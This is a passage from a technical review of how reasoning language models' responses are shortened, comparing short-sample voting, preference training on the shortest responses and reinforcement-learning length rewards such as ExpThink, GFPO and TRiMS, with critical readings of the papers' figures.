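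*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (February 2026) reports less favorable results. In its tests, a rule that favors short samples used modestly less compute than a vote among all samples but was consistently less accurate. The paper's own rule, which selects samples by a measure of reasoning effort instead of length, was at least as accurate as the full vote and used about half the compute.

The savings also shrink if the responses can't run at the same time. Hassid and colleagues tested a sequential version that stops each response once it becomes longer than the *m* shortest so far. This saves nothing if the responses run from longest to shortest. For the five responses above and *m* = 1, it takes an average of 6,230 tokens across all possible orders, compared with 4,500 in parallel.

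Even on parallel hardware, stopping when the shortest response finishes may not deliver the full savings. According to *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026), *k* long traces can fill a processor's memory before the shortest one finishes. The server then has to interrupt some of them, which makes it hard to tell which would have finished first. The paper's alternative is to finish all the responses and use their lengths to weight the votes, which gives up the savings from stopping early.

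An advantage of short-m@k is that its cutoff adapts to each question, whereas Rezazadeh and Davoodi applied the same word limit to all their traces. A trace of 9,000 words may be long for one problem and short for another.

### Short responses as training data

A developer who trains a model on selected responses has to generate the extra samples only once. To test this approach, Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses from QwQ-32B-Preview to each question in a mathematics training set at temperature 1.0 and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest correct response averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. Greedy decoding averaged 1,435, so the shortest response was 27% below the model's usual output. If response lengths are normally distributed, the gap between shortest and longest corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 24%, similar to what other researchers measured in reasoning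 models.

Chen and colleagues used these responses in several kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning used only the shortest response, while preference training also needed a rejected one. In preliminary tests, the longest response worked better as the rejected example than the greedy response, even though the greedy response resembles what the model writes in use. They suggest that the longest response gives a clearer contrast. Using it also makes the method depend more on how much response lengths vary, because the gap between the two examples depends on both ends of the distribution.

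The most effective method was SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) that needs no frozen reference model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to question *x*, it minimizes

$$-\log S\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a response, $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, *S* is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Dividing by length means that the loss compares average log-probabilities per token. The constant $\gamma$ sets how far the preferred response should be ahead.

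The table shows the results on MATH-500. The last three rows use trimmed responses instead of complete ones.

| Training method | Preferred example | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 93.0% | 2,408 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Shortest response | 93.2% | 2,360 | −2% |
| DPO | Shortest response | 94.0% | 1,930 | −20% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning term | Shortest response | 91.6% | 2,016 | −16% |
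| SimPO | Shortest response | 92.4% | 1,872 | −22% |
| SimPO | Cut after first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 | −58% |
| SimPO | Cut after second correct solution | 92.8% | 1,331 | −45% |
| SimPO | Cut to keep only distinct solutions | 91.8% | 1,286 | −47% |

With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so most of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The differences in length are much larger. Training on complete short responses reduced response length by at most 22%.

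The paper's results table shows a 44.7% reduction on MATH-500. Its best-known figure, 48.6%, is attributed to MATH-500 but is the reduction on ASDiv, a set of elementary-school problems. Both figures come from responses cut after the second correct solution. Selection alone achieved about half the reduction.

### Selected and trimmed responses compared

This experiment directly tests how much selection can achieve, because the selected and trimmed examples came from the same ten responses to each question. Chen and colleagues made the trimmed examples by having another model divide each response into solutions. They then cut each response at the chosen point and kept the shortest result for each question.

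| Example | Solutions | Tokens | Share of tokens up to the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 4.1 | 2,259 | 46.0% |
| Greedy response | 3.1 | 1,435 | 55.6% |
| Shortest response | 2.5 | 1,051 | 69.8% |
| Cut after second correct solution | 1.9 | 879 | 78.4% |
| Cut to distinct solutions | 1.6 | 857 | 86.8% |
| Cut after first correct solution | 1.1 | 681 | 99.5% |

Even the shortest response contained 2.5 solutions on average, and about 30% of its tokens came after the first correct answer. Cutting it there left 681 tokens, 35% fewer than selection alone. Selection could match this only with many more samples. If response lengths had the same relative spread for every question, the shortest response would average 681 tokens with about 90 samples under a normal distribution and more than 1,000 under a log-normal one.

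After SimPO training on the shortest responses, QwQ-32B-Preview produced 2.5 solutions per MATH-500 problem, compared with 1.4 after SimPO training on responses cut after the first solution. Selection trained the model toward the shorter responses it already produced, while trimming trained it to stop after one solution, which it rarely did by itself. Trimming also removed some checking that may have been useful, so Chen and colleagues preferred to keep a second solution.

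That version lost little accuracy on harder tests. On GPQA, it used 35% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.1%. On AIME 2024, it used 46% fewer tokens and solved 13 problems instead of 14.

### Preferring the shorter of two responses

Su and colleagues sampled two responses per question and trained the model with SimPO to prefer the shorter one, whether or not it was correct. This method requires no answer key and very little sampling. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview on GSM8K and MATH, and the average response became 30% to 60% shorter. Accuracy fluctuated during training but did not collapse.

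These savings are larger than the difference in length within the pairs would suggest. If response lengths follow a bell curve with a coefficient of variation of 25%, the shorter of two responses is on average only 14% below the mean. Preference training can reduce length by more than that because it teaches the model to favor shorter responses over longer ones, and the model can learn to write responses shorter than any of its examples. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't push the model away from long responses in this way.

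But much of the reduction came from wrong responses, which were longer to begin with. Correct responses became only 10% to 25% shorter. On GSM8K, wrong responses shrank by a much larger percentage than correct ones, whereas on MATH the two percentages were similar. The MATH results therefore seem to conflict with an overall reduction of at least 30%, unless the trained models also gave fewer wrong responses.

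Loops may explain part of the saving on wrong responses. Su and colleagues tested with greedy decoding and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and Pipis and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B loops often at low temperatures. If training prevents a few loops, the average length can fall sharply even though normal responses change little. This still saves money for anyone who pays for tokens, but the 10% to 25% figure is a better measure of how much overthinking the training removed from successful answers.

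Preferring shorter responses can also favor correct ones without an answer key, because when one response in a pair is right and the other is wrong, the wrong one is usually longer. On questions where the model stops reasoning early and answers wrongly, the same rule would favor the wrong answer.

### How much of the gap carries over

Fine-tuning on the shortest responses has shortened output by very different amounts. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* trained five ordinary models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the shortest correct response of 16. Hassid and colleagues took ten responses from QwQ-32B to each of 1,000 questions and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortest, the longest or a random one. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two R1-Distill models on their own shortest correct responses to about 10,000 MATH problems.

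| Fine-tuned model | Selected from | Test | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 10 | MATH-500 | 2% |
| Five ordinary models | 16 | GSM8K | 13% |
| Five ordinary models | 16 | MATH-500 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, taught by QwQ-32B | 10 | Three contests | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | MATH-500 | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | AIME 2024 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16 | AIME 2024 | 7% |

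The fourth row compares training on the shortest traces with training on random ones. The AIME rows count only correct responses.

Arora and Zanette measured a coefficient of variation of 27% in response length for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, so the shortest of 16 responses should be about 40% to 48% shorter than the average. Almost all of this gap seems to have carried over to the trained model, whose accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. The saving was much smaller on AIME, where the problems differ more from the training set.

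The 2% for QwQ-32B-Preview is harder to explain. Its responses varied by about a quarter of their mean, nearly as much as those of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so a lack of variation can't be the reason. Fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, and most tokens in a short response are ones the model would have written anyway. How much the few decisions to stop earlier influence the model may depend on the model itself and the training settings. Neither group tested this.

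Hassid and colleagues' student models had a different task, learning to reason from QwQ's traces. The 32B student trained on short traces was slightly more accurate on the contests than the one trained on random traces (57.9% vs. 56.3%). A 7B student also wrote 6% less when trained on short traces, but was no more accurate. Its responses averaged more than 23,000 tokens, so many probably reached the 32,768-token limit, which would hide some of the difference in length.

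Selecting from more samples gives diminishing returns. Pan and colleagues found that hundreds of samples brought only marginal gains. In the self-training study, the length of the selected responses fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, up to 256, so each further reduction of the same size required doubling the number of samples. Showing the model eight short human-written solutions in the prompt shortened its responses more than choosing the shortest of 256 did. Models trained using both example solutions and selection wrote 30% less on average, compared with 12% for selection alone.

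They also varied how short the preferred response was. Their full method recombines parts of sampled responses before selecting, then trains on pairs with a form of DPO. The table gives the average number of tokens in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct responses after training with the shortest, fifth-shortest or tenth-shortest candidate as the preferred response.

| Preferred example | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
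|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,709 | 5,407 | 7,346 | 6,892 |
| Tenth shortest | 2,427 | 4,027 | 6,576 | 5,555 |
| Fifth shortest | 2,376 | 3,958 | 6,471 | 5,441 |
| Shortest | 2,170 | 3,771 | 5,688 | 5,351 |

Shorter examples led to shorter responses on all four tests, with little change in accuracy. On three of them, the tenth-shortest example was enough to produce most of the reduction. Using the shortest example instead reduced length by a further 4% to 14%. Recombination adds candidates, so the tenth-shortest may still have been shorter than a typical response. The result still suggests that preference training doesn't need the shortest response, which is also the one most likely to be a lucky guess.

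### Pairs that are too similar

A narrow spread can make preference training unstable as well as less effective. Two correct responses of similar length often share most of their steps, so a change that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each response more likely. A small DPO step changes the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to

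$$\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

If the gradients overlap so much that the second term is larger, the preferred response becomes less likely even though training is supposed to promote it.

Pan and colleagues checked 1,000 pairs and found that 75.4% met the conditions for both responses to become less likely, while 21.2% met the conditions for both to become more likely. Only 3.4% met the conditions for the preferred response to become more likely and the rejected one less likely. Adding a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response gives $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ more weight. With pairs built around the shortest correct response, this term raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.4% to 92.8% and cut the average length of correct responses from 2,777 to 2,373 tokens.

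By contrast, when Chen and colleagues added a similar term, accuracy was lower and responses were slightly longer. Their rejected example was always the longest of ten responses, so the two responses in each pair may have differed enough for plain DPO to work. The models and settings also differed, and a gap of 2.4 points on 500 questions is weak evidence.

### Easy questions

Easy questions have many correct responses to choose from, which should make selection easier. In the self-training study, the combined method shortened responses to the two easiest levels of MATH by 20% to 40% and responses to harder levels by less. The researchers chose the shortest response to each question separately. If they had taken the shortest responses from the whole pool, the training set would have contained few hard questions.

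At answer time, however, selection is a poor way to reduce overthinking on easy questions. If every response is correct, a vote can't improve accuracy, and the extra responses only use more tokens. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's shortest response out of eight is 44% shorter than its average response. Running eight responses in parallel and stopping when the first one finishes would therefore use about 4.5 times as many tokens as answering once.

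Training on the shortest correct response also works less well if all the correct responses are long. In the earlier example of a model that always makes four checks, selection would save nothing, although trimming could remove 1,600 of the 2,100 tokens from any response. Real models vary more, but by Zhai and colleagues' measure, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 are closer to this case than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

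Rules for building pairs of responses can exclude questions whose responses vary little in length. One rule that Pan and colleagues tested, taken from the Kimi 1.5 model, pairs the shortest correct response with either a longer wrong response or a correct one at least 1.5 times as long. An easy question has few or no wrong responses, so the pair has to come from two correct ones. If lengths follow a bell curve with a coefficient of variation of 25%, the longest of 16 responses is typically about 2.6 times as long as the shortest. At 7%, it is only about 1.3 times as long, which is below the threshold, so the question usually provides no pair even if every response contains a lot of overthinking.

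Trimming responses after the second correct solution avoids this problem. After training on the trimmed responses, QwQ-32B-Preview used 49% fewer tokens on ASDiv and 46% fewer on GSM8K. Accuracy stayed at about 97% on ASDiv and rose from 94.8% to 96.0% on GSM8K. The model still gave two solutions per problem on both datasets, about as many as its training examples contained.

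## Reinforcement learning that rewards shorter responses

A developer who selects from a fixed set of responses can use only what the model wrote before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses after every update. A length that was unusually short at the start may be typical a hundred steps later, and the shortest responses then may be ones the original model would almost never have written. The initial range of lengths therefore limits how much the first update can shorten responses, but not necessarily how short they eventually become.

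### Whether the spread lasts

How much repeated selection can shorten responses depends on how the spread of their lengths changes during training. Suppose response lengths have a coefficient of variation of 25%, and each round of training lowers the average to that of the shorter half. The first round then shortens the average response by 20%. If the coefficient stays at 25%, ten rounds shorten it by 89% in total. If each round also narrows the spread as much as keeping only the shorter half would, the reductions quickly get smaller and their total never exceeds about 50%.

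In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked response lengths during about 55 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. (Bian also led the work on TRiMS.) The average response fell from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct response found so far for each problem fell from an average of about 5,500 tokens to 1,000. They conclude that the model finds short solutions much faster than it adopts them.

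The second curve is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a running minimum over all past steps, so it can never rise and would fall even if the model never changed. It also doesn't fit the training settings in the paper. With a batch size of 512, 55 steps would cover at most 28,160 of the roughly 40,000 problems, so most problems would come up once or not at all, and the minimum for each problem could hardly fall. The drop in average response length is easier to interpret, but it is only 21%.

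In a later test in the same paper, the researchers sampled 512 responses to each AIME 2024 problem from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before and after full training. The average length fell from 12,300 tokens to 5,500, while the average coefficient of variation rose from 0.29 to 0.66. Multiplying the two gives a standard deviation of about 3,600 tokens both before and after training. Training shortened the typical response without reducing this spread, so the trained model still wrote many responses far shorter than its own average.

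The spread clearly did not collapse, although two features of this test exaggerate the rise. Responses could have at most 16,384 tokens, which probably cut off many of the original model's long responses and made its lengths look more uniform. The coefficients also include wrong responses, which make up about 70% of the total on this contest.

### Following the shortest response so far

ExpThink, the method in that paper, uses the record for each problem as a moving target. If $l^*$ is the shortest correct length found so far, a response of length *l* earns

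$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it is correct and } l \le 1.1\,l^* \\ 0.5 & \text{if it is correct but longer} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

ShorterBetter, Yi and colleagues' training method, also trains toward the shortest correct response, but picks it from the current group of responses. Recording the shortest correct response throughout training sets a stricter target, but also keeps any lucky guess in the record.

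The reward for long correct responses turns out to be critical. The table shows R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after training with four values.

| Reward for a long correct response | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
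| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |

With a reward of zero, the model learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong. With the default of 0.5, it scored 7 points lower on AIME 2024 than with 0.7, although it showed no loss of accuracy compared with the untrained model. Reinforcement learning tends to raise accuracy, so a comparison with the untrained model can hide the accuracy lost to a length penalty.

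With the default reward, training shortened responses across five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 66% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 62% for the 7B version and 77% for Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B went from 5,315 tokens to 756, and its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%. Zhai and colleagues found that the wasted share of Qwen3's traces varies little from run to run. If its response lengths vary as little, a narrow initial spread did not prevent a large reduction here.

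### Changing the pool directly

Group filtered policy optimization (GFPO), a method from Shrivastava and colleagues, samples a group of responses to each question, keeps the *k* shortest and gives the rest an advantage of zero, so they don't affect the update. A short wrong response can be kept, but training makes it less likely because its advantage depends on its reward relative to those of the other kept responses.

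The starting point was Phi-4-reasoning, whose responses had grown during ordinary GRPO from an average of 9,500 tokens to 13,000 over five benchmarks. The researchers measure how much of that growth GFPO removes:

$$\frac{L_{\text{GRPO}} - L_{\text{GFPO}}}{L_{\text{GRPO}} - L_{\text{start}}}$$

Every run trained for 100 steps with 64 problems per step and kept at most eight responses per problem, the same number GRPO learned from. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

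| Responses kept | Share kept | Growth removed | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | | 9,500 | 69.2% |
| GRPO, all 8 | 100% | 0% | 13,000 | 72.1% |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 75% | 4.8% | 12,900 | 72.7% |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 50% | 29.7% | 12,000 | 73.4% |
| Shortest 6 of 16 | 38% | 36.2% | 11,800 | 72.3% |
| Shortest 4 of 16 | 25% | 44.2% | 11,500 | 72.0% |
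| Shortest 8 of 24 | 33% | 54.1% | 11,100 | 71.7% |
| Shortest 6 of 24 | 25% | 47.1% | 11,400 | 72.2% |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 17% | 58.2% | 11,000 | 72.3% |
| 4 to 8 of 16, by difficulty | 41% | 46.0% | 11,400 | 72.9% |
| Best 8 of 16 by reward per token | 50% | 79.5% | 10,200 | 71.7% |

These percentages look large because they are shares of the growth in response length. Keeping the shortest 4 of 24 responses during training led to responses 15% shorter than GRPO's, and the best method led to responses 22% shorter. Even those were longer than the model's responses before reinforcement learning.

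Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that length depends mainly on the share of responses kept. Their table only partly supports this. Among the runs with 16 responses, keeping fewer removed more of the growth in length, and the two runs that kept the shortest quarter had similar results. But keeping 8 of 24 removed more than keeping 6 of 24 on four of the five benchmarks. The version that adjusts to difficulty kept about 41% on average and still removed slightly more than keeping 4 of 16. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

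The ranking method mattered more than the number of responses kept. With 8 of 16 kept in both cases, ranking by length removed 29.7% of the growth and ranking by reward per token removed 79.5%. Ranking by reward per token favors short correct responses, but it also keeps some long wrong ones. Rewards for wrong answers can be negative, and dividing a negative reward by more tokens brings it closer to zero. A wrong response with a reward of −0.5 scores −0.0001 per token at 5,000 tokens and −0.000025 at 20,000, so the longer one ranks higher.

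Keeping long wrong responses in the group helps because they receive a negative advantage, so training pushes the model away from them. When GFPO keeps only the shortest responses, the model gets no direct signal against the long ones. Preference training benefited in a similar way from using the longest response as the rejected example.

GFPO showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy on any benchmark. But on AIME 2025, all nine GFPO versions scored between 68.5% and 70.8%, below GRPO's 72.4%. The benchmark has only 30 questions, so a significance test could easily miss a real loss of two points. However, all nine versions were compared with the same GRPO model, so a lucky GRPO run could also explain the pattern. GFPO also adds training time, since sampling 24 responses instead of 8 triples the number the model has to write, though the responses get shorter as training goes on.

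### A penalty of adjustable strength

Arora and Zanette compared how much response lengths varied before training with how much training shortened them, using the same model. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 3,200 problems for only 100 steps, with the penalty described earlier, whose strength depends on the weight $\alpha$. The second column shows how far the shortest of eight responses was below the average before training. The other columns show the reduction in tokens after training, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

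| Benchmark | Gap before training | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44% | 66% / −1.7 | 83% / −4.8 | 91% / −8.4 |
| MATH-500 | 32% | 37% / −2.2 | 48% / −4.1 | 59% / −8.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 26% | 16% / −3.3 | 27% / −4.0 | 31% / −6.4 |

On GSM8K, training at a weight of 0.2 cut the average response to 263 tokens, far below the roughly 870 that the shortest of eight responses would originally have had. On AIME 2024, the saving only matched the initial gap between the average response and the shortest of eight. The ranking of the benchmarks fits the idea that a wider spread in length allows more shortening, but three benchmarks that also differ in difficulty can't show that the spread was the reason.

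The shorter answers to easy questions were less accurate. At a weight of 0.2, the error rate on GSM8K rose from 8.0% to 12.8%. Because the model makes few mistakes on easy questions to begin with, a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points can mean 50% more mistakes.

The penalty doesn't account for all of the shortening either. With the penalty's weight set to zero, responses still became 18% shorter on GSM8K, 16% on MATH-500 and 8% on AIME 2024. Arora and Zanette traced this to software that averages the loss within each response, as the original GRPO does, and so favors short correct responses. After they corrected it, responses became 2% longer on MATH-500 and 8% longer on AIME 2024, but were still 12% shorter on GSM8K.

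They also fine-tuned the same model on the shortest correct response from a fixed pool of eight. This shortened MATH-500 responses by 66%, twice the initial gap, but accuracy fell from 93.2% to 78.2%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 56.3% to 18.3%. Fine-tuning on fixed examples can therefore also push a model past its initial spread, but here it reduced accuracy much more than reinforcement learning did for a similar reduction in length. Pan and colleagues lost far less accuracy with similar fine-tuning, so the training settings probably contributed to the drop.

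### A cap near the shortest correct length

TRiMS shortened the R1-Distill models' responses the most. It rewards only correct responses within a cap of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Bian and colleagues based the cap on their estimates of minimal sufficient length. Each pair of values lists the value before training first.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
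| MATH-500 | 82.3% → 83.4% | 4,619 → 836 | 91.0% → 91.4% | 3,683 → 712 |
| Minerva | 25.7% → 28.3% | 6,284 → 958 | 34.2% → 39.0% | 4,908 → 697 |
| AMC 2023 | 61.1% → 71.1% | 8,459 → 1,383 | 79.5% → 81.9% | 6,669 → 1,088 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% → 42.7% | 8,994 → 1,307 | 54.8% → 54.4% | 7,393 → 1,104 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2% → 29.8% | 12,303 → 2,197 | 51.7% → 49.6% | 10,689 → 1,531 |

The average saving was 83.5% for the 1.5B model and 84.2% for the 7B model. The paper's accuracy gains of 6.8% and 2.5% are relative changes, equal to about 3 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The 7B model lost 2 points on AIME 2024, equivalent to less than one question. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, savings exceeded 86% on every benchmark.

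These savings are far larger than one round of selection could achieve at the coefficients of variation measured in the distilled models. On AIME 2024, the trained model's responses were usually nearly as short as the shortest correct response among 512 samples from the original model, at least on problems where that response exceeded 2,048 tokens.

ExpThink and TRiMS trained the same 1.5B model on the same problems. They reached nearly equal accuracy on AIME 2024, but TRiMS used less than half as many tokens (2,197 vs. 5,350). TRiMS also gives long correct responses no reward, the setting that ruined accuracy in ExpThink. Their length targets may explain the difference. TRiMS stops encouraging shorter responses at 2,048 tokens, whereas ExpThink's target is the shortest response so far, even if it was short by luck. The methods also differ in other ways that could explain the results.

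TRiMS was less stable with GRPO's usual scaling of advantages than with its own. With the usual scaling, the reward dropped sharply near step 280, and accuracy on AMC 2023 fell below 5% partway through training. With TRiMS's scaling, accuracy stayed above 10%.

A model trained with TRiMS seems to write less of everything, including productive steps. Bian and colleagues suggest that TRiMS mainly removes hesitation, because words such as "wait" and "however" fell by 85% on AIME 2024, from 41.0 to 6.3 per response. But total length also fell by 82% to 86%, so these words became hardly any rarer per token.

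### Cutting off the longest responses

Wu and colleagues intervene in a much smaller share of responses. Their method, dynamic outlier truncation, looks only at groups in which all 32 responses are correct. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths, it cuts off any response that exceeds

$$T = \mu + 3\sigma$$

by at least 32 tokens, and then grades the shortened text. A response that loses its final answer becomes wrong. If it is the only one in the group, GRPO gives it an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others +0.18, so a group that had no training signal now discourages extreme length.

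This works only with large groups. In a group of eight responses, none can be more than 2.65 standard deviations above the mean length, even if seven are the same length and one is far longer, so no response could reach a threshold of three. With 32 responses, the maximum is 5.57.

The cuts affect fewer than 0.5% of responses, but training with them shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average response on AIME 2024 from 15,498 tokens to 5,151 and raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 52.2%. The same training without the cuts produced most of this change, reaching 6,879 tokens (83% of the total saving) and 51.5% accuracy. It limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, which strongly favored shorter responses from a model that averaged 15,498, even without an explicit penalty.

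Training collapsed when the threshold was one or two standard deviations instead of three. If lengths followed a bell curve, a threshold of one standard deviation would cut off 16% of the responses in these groups, most of them ordinary. Applying the cuts to all groups instead of only the fully correct ones lowered AIME 2024 accuracy to 47.8% and barely shortened responses any further.

The training limit can also be too low for a stronger model. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses to AIME 2024 shrank from 10,299 tokens to 2,622, but its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 65.3%. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was unchanged. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model kept its AIME accuracy and still used 60% fewer tokens.

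### Making some responses longer

The methods so far all push toward shorter responses. CARE, the method of He and colleagues, decides the direction for each question. It sorts 16 responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. If $y$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = y + d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where *d* is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is and 0 if they tie. When all 16 responses are correct, the halves tie and length has no effect on the reward. CARE therefore applies no direct pressure to the questions on which overthinking is easiest to identify.

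The table compares Qwen3 models before training, after GRPO with no length term, and after CARE. It gives average accuracy and token count across MATH-500 and three contests from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1% / 11,586 | 41.2% / 9,049 | 43.8% / 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7% / 11,078 | 54.8% / 7,767 | 57.4% / 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% / 11,200 | 58.6% / 8,371 | 59.6% / 7,707 |

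CARE was the most accurate and used the fewest tokens at each size, but GRPO alone provided 74% to 81% of its token savings. Here too, a 6,144-token limit during training probably caused much of the saving. The fair comparison for CARE is with GRPO alone. CARE used 8% to 11% fewer tokens than GRPO and was 1 to 2.6 points more accurate.

He and colleagues developed CARE after simpler rewards did not work as intended. They first trained Qwen3-4B with the reward $y - L/L_{\max}$ on every question. Responses became shorter for a while without losing accuracy, then grew again, mainly because wrong responses got longer. The researchers suspect that continued pressure to be brief damages the model's ability to finish a solution and makes more and more responses incoherent.

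That reward gives zero to a correct response of the maximum length, the same as an immediate wrong answer. If every response in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest advantage, so the model learns to give up quickly on hard questions. The opposite reward, which favored long responses, also failed. Responses grew as intended, but later in training the added text increasingly repeated the same reasoning.

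### Easy and hard questions compared

Arora and Zanette's penalty cut a much larger share of tokens on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. Other methods do not show this pattern. TRiMS shortened the 1.5B model's responses by 78% to 84% at every difficulty level of MATH-500, with the largest percentage reduction at the hardest level. The reduction in tokens varied more, from about 1,900 per response on level 1 to 6,200 on level 5.

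The ExpThink paper reports opposite trends in two analyses of MATH-500. When the researchers sorted problems by official level, savings fell from 80% on level 1 to 65% on level 5. When they sorted problems into fifths by the length of the original model's responses, savings rose from 60% in the shortest fifth to 73% in the longest. The second method is biased toward showing a rise because the longest fifth includes responses that were long by chance, which would probably have been shorter on a second run even without training. The official levels are therefore the better guide.

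ExpThink's design makes smaller savings on hard problems less predictable than the paper suggests. It divides advantages by the number of correct responses in the group rather than by the standard deviation. The difference in advantage between a short and a long correct response is therefore 0.5 divided by that number, or 0.25 with two correct responses and 0.03 with sixteen. This makes the pressure to shorten eight times as strong on the harder problem, the one with two correct responses, although the pressure to be correct is also stronger there.

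On AIME 2025, one version of GFPO removed more of the growth in response length on easy questions, and another removed more on hard ones. The first, which ranks responses by reward per token, removed 122% of the growth on the easiest quarter of the questions, making responses shorter than before reinforcement learning, and 57% on the hardest quarter. The second, which keeps four responses on easy questions and eight on hard ones, removed 38% and 60%, even though it filters responses to easy questions more strictly. Pressure to shorten responses to one kind of question seems to carry over to the other.

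### Code, science and open-ended tasks

Most of these methods train only on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The shortening carries over to other subjects, but often less strongly. With outlier truncation, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 38% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench and 63% fewer on AIME 2024, and its accuracy on code rose from 31.8% to 34.8%. ExpThink shortened the same model's code responses by 30%, about half its reduction in mathematics. Increases in length can carry over too. In the GFPO experiments, which included no code in training, GRPO lengthened Phi-4-reasoning's code responses from 10,300 tokens to 13,900 with no gain in accuracy, and GFPO's ranking by reward per token brought them down to 11,000.

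Some reported gains in other subjects probably reflect a poor starting score. In the ExpThink paper, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 16.0% to 25.4% on GPQA Diamond. Guessing would give 25%, and DeepSeek reports 33.8% for the model before ExpThink's training. Many of the original responses must have hit the token limit or failed to give an answer in the expected form. Shorter responses finish more often, which helps under a tight limit, but it doesn't mean the model reasons better about science. The same caution applies to TRiMS, which raised this model's score from 38.1% to 48.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while cutting tokens by 77%.

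Small models can also lose skills outside mathematics. At a weight of 0.1, Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses to logic puzzles by 56%, and accuracy fell from 45.0% to 32.9%. However, results varied widely between training runs, and training without the penalty also lowered accuracy, to 39.0%. On the same puzzles, the penalty shortened the 7B model's responses by 36%, and accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points.

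Tasks such as advice and creative writing raise a further difficulty because they have no correct answer. A separate model typically scores each response, and the scores within a group can be close together. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* how a length term can then reverse what the model learns. For example, if four responses have quality scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54, and the last two earn a bonus of 0.05 for being short, the average rises from 0.57 to 0.595. The second response, which was better than average, now has a negative advantage, and the third, which was worse than average, has a positive one. If the quality scores were 1 and 0, the same bonus would not cause this reversal.

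Applying an existing length-control method to stored groups of responses changed the sign of 11.73% of advantages with graded scores and 0.30% with scores reduced to two values. The paper's own method calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to responses that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such responses, so no advantage can change sign. The bonus is larger when the good responses are similar in quality and smaller when one is clearly better.

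Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 13,000 open-ended prompts. Their method made responses about 32% shorter than training for quality alone did, and average scores on three benchmarks hardly changed (32.0 to 32.3 for Qwen3-4B and 60.3 to 60.0 for GLM). Two existing methods shortened responses by similar amounts but lost 3 to 5.5 points. Despite the stable averages, GLM's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 53.0 to 39.0. Little of this drop was related to length, since training for quality alone had already lowered the score to 40.1.

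## Methods that do not wait for a short sample

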